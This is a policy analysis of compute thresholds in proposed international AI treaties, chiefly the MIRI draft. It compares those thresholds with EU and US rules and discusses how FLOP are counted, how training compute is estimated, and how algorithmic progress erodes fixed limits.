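A model trained only on protein or gene sequences could reach a worrying level of ability in biology with far fewer FLOP than a general chatbot would need. All of its compute goes to one subject, while a chatbot must also learn language, programming and facts about thousands of other subjects.

President Biden's executive order of 2023, since rescinded, tried to allow for this. Developers had to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold was 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly sets lower declaration thresholds for its more dangerous chemicals. But the word "primarily" let developers avoid the order's lower threshold, because a model whose training data was 40 per cent biological sequences would have fallen under the general one.

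None of the treaty drafts with numerical limits has a separate threshold for biology. A biological model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would have been reportable under Biden's order, but *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would not restrict it. Under the MIRI draft, it would need the inspectors' approval like any other run of that size. The MIRI draft may treat such models more leniently than general ones, because Article VIII encourages research in drug discovery and other specialised fields, and the treaty body can grant exemptions for medical technology. This makes sense in an agreement against superintelligence, since a protein model is unlikely to escape human control, but it offers little protection against someone who wants to design a toxin.

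A lower threshold for biology would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would also burden laboratories working on vaccines and medicines. Inspectors would also have to examine the training data to decide which threshold applied. Miotti's 2023 treaty needs no second threshold because it bans "highly dangerous" systems of any size, but someone must then find out which systems those are.

### Harm from small models

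Small models can carry out fraud and disinformation. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) breaks historical cases, such as the disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum and a business email scam, into tasks and estimates the computing power that AI models would need to do them. It considers only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, would provide more computing power than the paper's upper estimate for every campaign, and they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

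Puri also compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and that nobody has fully proved that models this small could run the campaigns. The evidence is stronger for some individual tasks. In one study he cites, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group.

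Thresholds low enough to cover the harmful campaigns would also cover ordinary uses of AI. Puri measured five such uses, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training a system that recommends products, and each needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. Ansari again warns that a threshold low enough to stop the attacks would disrupt much academic and commercial work. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar concern even about a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which it calls the most cautious option but says may create unnecessary burdens.

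Puri's results concern the compute needed to run models, and a model that takes little compute to run can take a lot to train. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would need approval under the MIRI draft. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft would prohibit. A low training threshold could therefore block some future small models. It would not affect those already on people's computers, and there will be more of them by the time states could agree on a treaty. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects any frontier capability to become widely available within a year.

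### Rules for counting FLOP

Even for an ordinary training run, the total depends on the counting rules. Scher and colleagues count either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer performs 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers. If two 8-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation, the equivalent is 8 × 10²³, which falls in the middle tier. The raw total is higher, so it applies and puts the run above the strict threshold. This rule removes any advantage from switching to less precise numbers.

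The next difficulty is whether to count the arithmetic a model needs or the arithmetic the chips perform. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. This can raise the work from six FLOP per parameter per token, the figure in the usual formula, to about eight. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 6.7 trillion tokens would then take 8 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula, but almost 1.1 × 10²⁴ according to a counter on the chips. If the legal limit fell between these figures, a developer using the formula and an inspector reading the counter could honestly disagree about whether the run was legal.

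Reinforcement learning creates more room for disagreement because updating the parameters is only part of the computation. The model must first generate answers, which takes two FLOP per parameter for each token. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adds another two when developers use a reference model, an unchanged copy that helps keep the trained model from drifting too far. Another model often grades the answers. The table shows a run that post-trains an older model with 30 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using a grader of the same size.

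| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the parameters | 7.2 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Also generating the answers | 9.6 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Also the reference model | 1.2 × 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Also the grader | 1.4 × 10²³ | Prohibited |

The MIRI draft's definition of a training run is broad enough to cover all four rows, but it does not explicitly include them. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends that researchers report their total compute and how they divide it among generating answers, updating the model and grading. A treaty could require developers to declare the same breakdown, so that inspectors could apply one rule to all of them.

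A treaty also needs a rule for work spread over several runs. The MIRI draft counts a large search for good training settings as a training run if it changes parameters. If a developer tries 50 settings at 3 × 10²² FLOP each, the search totals 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is illegal, although each trial would be eligible for approval on its own. Ansari also notes that what counts as a "distinct model" becomes unclear when developers repeatedly refine a prototype or combine several models into one system.

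Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 covers only each model's final training run. Counting experiments as well would probably reverse the order and rank GPT-5, the better model, higher. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. But much of the experimental work contributes to several models, so a treaty would need a rule for dividing the compute among them.

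*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that counting rules should be hard to game, be consistent across companies and countries, and not discourage developers from reducing risks. These aims can conflict. Counting every operation leaves the fewest loopholes, but a developer close to the limit would have to give up some capability to make room for safety training. Exempting safety training would remove that penalty, but it would also give developers a reason to label as much of their post-training as possible as safety work.

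## Setting tier boundaries by the training compute of existing models

Nobody can calculate how much compute makes a model dangerous, so drafters and legislators have mostly based tier boundaries on existing models. They estimate how much compute those models took to train, judge whether the models are safe enough, and set the threshold below, at or above that amount. MIRI set its strict threshold slightly below the training compute of some of the leading open models of 2025. The EU set its threshold at about the level of GPT-4, and the Biden administration set one above every model then in use.

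### Estimating a model's training compute

Some developers publish the training compute of their models. For other models, outsiders estimate it from either the parameters and training data or the chips, running time and utilisation. In *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, the research group Epoch AI prefers the first method when the details are public, because the second usually requires guessing the utilisation.

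The first method needs an adjustment for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. For example, DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek made R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token, so its estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP implies about 14 trillion tokens of training data.

Epoch AI illustrates the second method with iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100, which could mean 250 chips for ten days. It did not state the numerical precision. Epoch AI assumes 16 bits, at which a V100 reaches 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30 per cent:

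2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, which would put the total here between 8.1 × 10²¹ and 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. The MIRI draft's monitored threshold of 10²² falls within that range, so an outsider could not tell whether such a run needed approval. Better data on utilisation would help, but Epoch AI had these figures for only 22 models in an analysis of training compute growth.

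Epoch AI gives each estimate a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The range is a factor of 3 in either direction when the developer has reported the main facts, 10 when something important is ambiguous, and 31 when analysts must assume plausible values for the hardware and training time. GPT-4 is in the last group because its estimate relies on second-hand reports. Its central estimate is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from roughly 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. GPT-4 would fall in the MIRI draft's middle tier at the bottom of that range and would exceed every threshold now in law at the top.

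When developers disclose almost nothing, analysts can infer compute from benchmark scores. They fit a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then use it to estimate a new model's compute from its score. This is circular if the estimates are used to study how compute affects capability, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such studies. The method could also lead negotiators to set a threshold too high. For example, efficient methods might let a developer train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP that scores like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵. If negotiators judged the model safe and set the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵, they would allow others to use the same methods with five times the compute.

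The estimates may also cover different compute from the legal totals. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately, while the EU's total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A model whose estimate in the database is just below a threshold could therefore exceed it under the legal definition.

### Reference models

The table lists the models most useful for setting tier boundaries. The three oldest figures come from a table by Epoch AI. The figures for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues, and the GPT-4 figure comes from Pistillo and colleagues, who cite Epoch AI's database. The figure for xAI's two Grok models is an outside estimate.

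| Model | Developer and year | Estimated FLOP | Highest line passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 10²² |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, 2021 | 1 × 10²⁴ | About level with 10²⁴ |
| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
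| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

Treaty drafters have better information for setting a low compute threshold than a high one. Several models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP have public parameters, so anyone can study and test them. Most models trained with nearly 10²⁶ FLOP or slightly more are closed, and their developers say little about how they trained them.

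The closed frontier models of 2026 appear to have no public estimates of their training compute, which seriously weakens the method. Drafters could extrapolate from Epoch AI's finding that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. A year of growth at that rate from Grok 4 would give about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above the strict threshold in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. But GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, so the trend is a poor guide to any particular model. A government that wanted to set a boundary exactly at the frontier would have to get the figures from developers.

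Figures for older models can also vary between datasets. Pistillo and colleagues, using Epoch AI's data from July 2024, count two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2017. In Epoch AI's more recent table, the largest model of 2017 used 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundredth of that amount, and no model exceeds 10²³ FLOP until 2019. Either the estimates changed or the two lists include different models.

### How legislators chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

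The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold covered the largest models of the time, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports suggesting that negotiators had earlier considered a threshold above 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold without new legislation.

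The 10²⁶ threshold was originally meant to cover only future models. When President Biden's executive order adopted it in October 2023, no known model had reached it, and it was about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute. Two RAND experts had recommended similar thresholds to Senate committees that year, one at 10²⁶ and the other at 10²⁷.

| Line | Instrument | Position when chosen | Status |
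|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, 2024 | At the largest existing models | In force |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order, 2023 | Above all known models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 10²⁶ and $100 million of compute | California's SB 1047, 2024 | Above all known models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53, 2025 | Probably below Grok 3 and Grok 4 | In force |

A threshold set above the training compute of the largest existing models is soon overtaken. If that compute grows 4.4-fold a year, the largest models will reach a threshold five times higher in about 13 months. California's SB 53 used the same compute threshold as the earlier SB 1047, but by then the largest models had probably passed it.

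Legislators chose all of these thresholds by deciding which models they wanted to cover, not by measuring danger. The thresholds could be approximate because exceeding one leads mainly to reports, tests and security measures.

### MIRI's reasons for a line below the frontier

MIRI says it wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. Setting a compute limit too low would give up a great deal of value, while setting it too high could be disastrous. MIRI recommends caution because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train superintelligence or an AI that can do AI research by itself.

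The argument depends on the fact that a treaty body can raise a limit that proves too low but can't undo a loss of control. Suppose that raising the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP added a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. To justify the change, the extra benefits would have to be worth more than a thousandth of everything that extinction would destroy, which is a very demanding test. However, the same reasoning could justify lowering the limit to 10²³ or 10²². It gives drafters a reason to stay below the frontier but doesn't establish how far below. MIRI says it is not tied to its particular numbers.

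MIRI also expects the agreement to take effect a year or two after it made the proposal. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what took 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of the proposal. The limit is below DeepSeek-V3's training compute, but models trained at the limit could match or exceed DeepSeek-V3 by the time the ban began, which would provide the "breathing room" that Scher and colleagues wanted.

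Another reason is that frontier models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. In 2025, MIRI pointed out that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons, and that OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Automated research would also undermine the agreement's restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues think those restrictions are enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If anyone could run an AI with the same skills, tracking those people would achieve much less.

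MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems, not to stop all progress. It hopes such systems would require more capability than any current model has, but it does not know how much more, so it recommends staying below the frontier. Someone worried about job losses might instead want a limit so low that no new model ever surpasses today's, because even small improvements could put people out of work.

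MIRI wanted the monitored threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained with about 10²² FLOP have a good record. AlphaFold 2, the protein model that DeepMind released in 2020, took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP according to Epoch AI, so the draft would not require monitoring of a similar training run. GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion fall in the middle tier. Scher and colleagues argue that supervising that tier would also be useful because tests of the new models would show whether algorithms were still improving despite the ban on research. If they were, the treaty body could lower the thresholds.

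### The case for a higher line

A lower threshold affects more useful work. Pistillo and colleagues argue that thresholds below the frontier would burden developers and regulators with many more models, and that these smaller general-purpose models had not posed extreme risks when they wrote. They were considering duties such as reporting and evaluation, and a ban would sacrifice more. MIRI's draft reduces the loss by letting people keep using existing models, including ones far above the threshold. The world would still lose future improvements, which are harder to value than products already on sale.

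A higher threshold is also easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden sites fails first, somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents, while tracking new chips and supervising declared sites remain feasible. At 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation, a site of that size performs about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A treaty that relied on finding hidden sites would therefore need a threshold of roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to have a good chance of catching a violator within a year. That is close to the training compute of Grok 4 and about 300 times MIRI's strict threshold.

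MIRI accepts that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips, but it chose not to give that difference much weight. One reader of its explanation thought a plan should avoid depending on a compute limit, because no government could enforce one if superintelligence needed only 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. This is a fair warning about relying on compute limits alone. But the ease of detecting large runs is no evidence that smaller ones are safe, so it can't determine how much compute is dangerous.

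Another reader, who sympathised with the proposal, objected that 10²⁴ is so far below the EU's 10²⁵ and California's 10²⁶ that officials may dismiss it. The reader suspected that political feasibility, not safety analysis, had determined the existing thresholds. MIRI's authors largely agreed and said they had concentrated on the safety analysis, which they hoped would be useful to today's regulators and future negotiators.

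The reply is reasonable, but it does not solve the political problem. A government that requires only a notice at 10²⁵ FLOP would have to explain why it now supported a ban at a tenth of that level. The objection is slightly overstated, though, since Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models. Both MIRI's 10²⁴ and the EU's 10²⁵ were set by looking at existing models and choosing whether to put the line above or below them, rather than derived from MIRI's safety analysis or from an EU measurement of danger.

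### From a safe record to safe new models

MIRI's method assumes that if existing models at some level of compute have been safe, new models at that level will be too. PaLM and DeepSeek-V3 provide a test. Google published PaLM in April 2022, and DeepSeek-V3, which came two and a half years later, took only about a fifth more compute to train. Yet Scher and colleagues still described DeepSeek-V3 as near the state of the art in August 2025, when PaLM was long out of date. If negotiators in 2022 had judged PaLM harmless and allowed training up to twice its compute, they would have permitted DeepSeek-V3 and R1 without having seen anything like them. Neither model has caused a catastrophe, but the negotiators could not have predicted that from PaLM's record.

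The MIRI draft reduces this problem by restricting research and allowing only whitelisted techniques in monitored runs. But the whitelist could include anything invented before the agreement took effect. A developer could combine several recent techniques in one run just below 10²⁴ FLOP, and that combination would have no safety record. The inference from existing models is even weaker under a law such as the EU's, which does not limit new methods.

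Even with fixed methods, the record is short. If developers had trained 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, the top of Scher and colleagues' range, and each had an independent 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the probability of seeing no disasters would be about one in twenty. The record is therefore only weak evidence against a per-model risk that would be intolerable over the next hundred models.

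It is also hard to establish that an existing model is safe. MIRI notes that evaluations may miss some of a model's abilities, may not reflect real conditions, and may ignore how AIs interact. In 2025 it judged that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the sense that mattered for its agreement. Negotiators would find that judgement harder to make now that Anthropic has withheld Mythos because it can carry out cyberattacks, at least if their treaty also covered misuse.

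Post-training can make a model more dangerous after negotiators have judged it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements can be worth 5 to 30 times as much training compute, and they suggest setting the threshold lower as a safety buffer. If negotiators considered GPT-4 safe at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, dividing by 5 to 30 would give a threshold between about 7 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though GPT-4 had already had some post-training. MIRI's strict threshold falls within this range, but MIRI did not derive it this way. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that open models may need lower thresholds for some duties, because other people can train them further and the developer can't withdraw them.

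### Naval and nuclear precedents

Scher and colleagues cite arms-control treaties to show that states have accepted numerical limits, even ones below what they already had. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the warships that each navy had to scrap.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a good precedent for basing a limit on what already exists. It capped new battleships at 35,000 tons but let Britain keep HMS Hood, which was larger. The MIRI draft would similarly let people keep existing models that nobody could legally train again. The naval treaty also listed by name the ships each country could keep. If an AI treaty listed models this way, negotiators would not need to estimate how much compute was used to train each one.

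But the naval powers were trying to balance their fleets, not to stay below an unknown danger level. A navy that cheated by a few thousand tons gained a small advantage, whereas MIRI fears that a single training run above the wrong level could be fatal. The naval treaty also limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the powers began to compete in cruisers. A cap on training compute could similarly push developers towards inference and other methods that the cap does not count.

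Scher and colleagues say the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads, which they compare to the larger training runs that more capable models require. The treaty's limit of 150 kilotons was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so it left much weapons development legal. In that respect it is more like a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP than one of 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's drafters also knew what a 150-kiloton explosion does, while MIRI has to guess what a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce.

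Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent the disputes that vaguer wording would cause. But this depends on how well compliance can be measured, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but seismic readings gave only approximate yields, and many seismologists thought the tests had complied. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on ways to measure explosions at the test site. Outside estimates of training compute are uncertain by a factor of three even when developers disclose the main facts, so a rival could seldom prove from a distance that a run had slightly exceeded its limit. Inspectors could measure compute more precisely at declared data centres, but they could not inspect data centres they did not know about.

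## How tiers would be revised as training becomes more efficient

A threshold fixed in FLOP permits more capable models every year, because training keeps getting more efficient. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training data. The faster efficiency improves, the more often a treaty body would have to revise its thresholds. The main estimates of the rate of improvement range from about 2x to 60x a year.

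### Measuring algorithmic progress

Suppose one model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a year later another developer matches its performance with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute needed for that capability has fallen fourfold in a year. To measure this, researchers need the training compute of both models and a test on which the models score the same.

The measured rate of progress depends on the performance level chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a 2020 study which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Progress would have looked slower with an easier target, because early methods could reach it with only a little more compute than later ones, and faster with a harder target, because early methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount.

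The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's loss from its parameters and training data, then replaced both quantities with "effective" ones that grow exponentially over time:

effective parameters = actual parameters × e^(a × years)

effective data = actual data × e^(b × years)

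A newer model therefore performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more data. The formula, fitted to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, implies that the compute needed for a given performance fell to about a third each year. Scher and colleagues relied on this figure when they wrote the MIRI draft, but it covers only pre-training and doesn't extend past 2023.

A simpler method is to pick a capability level, note each time someone reaches it with less compute than before, and draw a line through those points. This measures how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability, not how quickly better methods advance the frontier. Progress at the frontier may be slower, because followers can train on a larger model's outputs and already know that the capability is possible.

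### The competing estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also led by Ho, puts progress at about 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. Its main method estimates how much capability rises with compute within Meta's Llama families and attributes the remaining differences between models to better methods. The Llama estimate uses only 12 models, which explains much of the uncertainty. When Ho's group drew lines through individual models instead, they found rates from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x, and called this approach "quite unreliable".

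MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses that simpler approach. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes gains from post-training, and fits a separate line for each capability level. The median rate is 16x a year, and an average weighted by how reliable the author judged each line to be is about 60x.

At such rates, a new model can outperform an older one and still fall in a lower tier. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. According to MIRI's analysis, the newer model outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, roughly 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The older model would fall in the MIRI draft's prohibited tier and the newer one in its middle tier. The newer model writes much longer answers, though, so extra compute for inference offsets some of the saving in training.

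Readers of the analysis objected that the lines for different capability levels imply very different rates, including one of almost 30,000x a year. They also noted that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. One critic blamed the result on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, but withdrew the claim when the author removed both and still found a median of 16x. The author's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x.

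Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and gives a best guess of 10x, with a range of 2x to 50x. It warns that all the estimates are based on limited data. Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures of about 3x to 4x a year, but one describes training compute, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, and one comes from the falling price of running models.

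The lowest figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), for which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations and compared how much compute each needed. At small scales, all the innovations of 2012 to 2023 together saved less than 100x, while Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies 22,000x. Most of the gap closes if the savings grow with the size of the run. Savings from the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, grew in this way because it gained more from extra compute than the design it replaced. For a run of about 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total saving of 3,360x, or 2.1x a year.

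That result is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the experiments did not test the effect of better data, which may matter more than the methods they did test. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared model recipes and datasets from 2019 with their modern successors and found that better data had contributed more than better recipes to the improvement in pre-training.

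### From the prohibited tier to the unmonitored one

The MIRI draft's strict threshold is 100 times its monitored threshold. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to cross the middle tier is:

years = log(100) ÷ log(r)

| Estimate | Annual rate | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 4.2 years |
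| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10x | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | 1.1 years |

After that time, a developer could, without telling anyone, train a model that would be illegal today. MIRI's overall estimate of 20x puts that time at a year and a half. MIRI expected its agreement to take a year or two to enter into force, so by its later figures, by the time the ban began developers might need no approval to train models with today's prohibited capabilities.

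This calculation assumes that progress is steady whatever the size of the run. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the savings are smaller in smaller runs, so the last part of the fall to 10²² FLOP would take longer than the first. They also suggest that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, since developers could not use, or easily discover, methods that work best at large scale. A cap would then slow the efficiency gains that weaken it. But Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger runs.

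The catch-up rates also rest on the assumption that followers have more advanced models to catch up with. Under the MIRI draft, the compute needed to reach existing capabilities could keep falling, but new capabilities might come much more slowly without larger models for developers to learn from.

### Lowering the thresholds

The most direct response to more efficient training is to lower the thresholds. In the MIRI draft, the treaty body proposes changes, and the United States or China can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it in the Executive Council.

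Thirty days is short enough to keep up with any of the estimated rates of efficiency improvement. If training efficiency improves 3x a year, the compute needed for a capability falls by about 9 per cent in that time. At 60x a year, it falls by 29 per cent. The Chemical Weapons Convention took almost eighteen months to add the Novichok agents to its schedules. Over a similar period, the compute needed would fall fivefold at 3x and more than 450-fold at 60x, so a treaty on training compute could not rely on that procedure.

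The MIRI draft gives most members no vote on changes to the thresholds, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure lets every member vote on a change if any of them objects. A country such as Brazil might therefore join at one threshold and later be bound by a much lower one that it had never accepted. Scher and colleagues defend restricting the vote by arguing that an agreement can adapt faster when fewer parties have to approve changes.

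An emergency change could also interrupt a training run already under way. Suppose a laboratory has approval for a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the Director-General lowers the strict threshold to 3 × 10²³ partway through. The draft has no rule protecting runs in progress, and it requires a state that discovers a run above the thresholds to halt it until the treaty body allows it to resume. The laboratory would probably have to stop.

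The thirty-day limit guards against an overzealous official, but it also lets either of the two powers restore the old threshold by not approving the change, even if the danger remains. A government that expected to benefit from the higher threshold would have a reason to withhold approval. The draft does not say whether the Director-General could renew the change.

Every member could instead consent to a timetable when it ratifies the treaty. The thresholds might fall by a third every four months, or by a factor of about 3.4 a year, unless the Executive Council voted to stop the reductions. The limits would then tighten without further action. But negotiators would have to choose a rate when the evidence supports annual efficiency gains of anything from 2x to 50x. If they chose 3x and the true rate was 20x, the treaty would still fall behind by a factor of almost seven each year. If they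 chose 20x and the research slowed, the treaty would soon ban harmless work.

### When the tiers reach home computers

Lowering the thresholds works only while the training runs and hardware they cover are uncommon. Scher and colleagues point out that the cluster limit would have to fall along with the training thresholds, since the same hardware could train a more capable model each year. If training efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years.

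MIRI estimates that a fast home computer has perhaps a third of an H100's capacity. The table shows when the cluster limit would fall to that level. It also shows when one such computer could train, in a month, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, again assuming 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation.

| Annual rate | Cluster limit falls to one home computer | Home computer can train the model in a month |
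|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.5 years | 6.4 years |
| 6x | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 10x | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 60x | 11 months | 1.7 years |

Faster chips would bring these dates forward. If home computers also improved 32-fold a decade, the rate Gundlach and colleagues give for Moore's law, the 6.4 years would become 4.9. But home computers have little memory for training large models, which would push the dates back. So would smaller gains from better methods, which Gundlach and colleagues find may have cut the compute needed by only about 20x in a decade at very small scales. The later figures in the table are therefore rough, but the cluster limit could become unworkable well before a home computer could train anything dangerous.

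Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and write that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They would rather slow the gains in training efficiency that make such monitoring necessary.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a limit on compute would fail without them. They worry about sudden gains in efficiency as well as the steady annual ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. A similar jump could leave the thresholds far too high before the treaty body noticed. A different approach to AI that needed little compute could make the thresholds irrelevant.

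If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, from the closely related draft on the book's website, lists the research that would come under control:

- better methods for creating frontier models
- training that is spread over many sites or designed for consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

The treaty body could later move the boundary between controlled and banned research. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research. The restrictions would cover much more than superintelligence, including methods that only make AI cheaper to use. They would also raise constitutional problems in the United States. The draft's notes cite a 1979 case in which the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled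 on whether such secrecy violates free speech.

If better data drives most of the progress, the restrictions would have to cover data too. The MIRI draft's definition of frontier methods includes data curation and generation. But many companies clean and filter data for ordinary reasons, and an inspector may find it harder to recognise an unusually good filter than a new training algorithm.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, lead author of the MIRI draft, lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to check compliance, some of which are not yet ready. They include rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors at AI companies, international search warrants, and AI systems that screen a company's code for banned work. Inspectors could also test new models for capability gains that the declared methods don't explain, and the treaty body could use the results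 to judge whether its thresholds needed lowering.

Small experiments are the main gap. About half the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size. He expects researchers to need more hardware to confirm that an idea works at scale, which would make their work easier to detect. He thinks AI systems that do research would be easy to copy and hard to find, but that monitoring them would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

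A ban would deter many researchers and investors even if it didn't catch everyone. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If it fell to 10 per cent and progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, slowed in proportion, a rate of 3x a year would become about 1.1x. The compute needed for a given capability would then take 42 years instead of 4.2 to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP. If the original rate were 60x a year, the same fall would take about 11 years instead of 1.1. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. Scher acknowledges that the guess is speculative, but the calculation shows that an imperfect ban could still make infrequent revision workable.

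MIRI accepts that some research might evade the ban, and that its monitoring threshold is a gamble that such research would not make 10²² FLOP enough to train superintelligence.

### Raising or lifting the tiers

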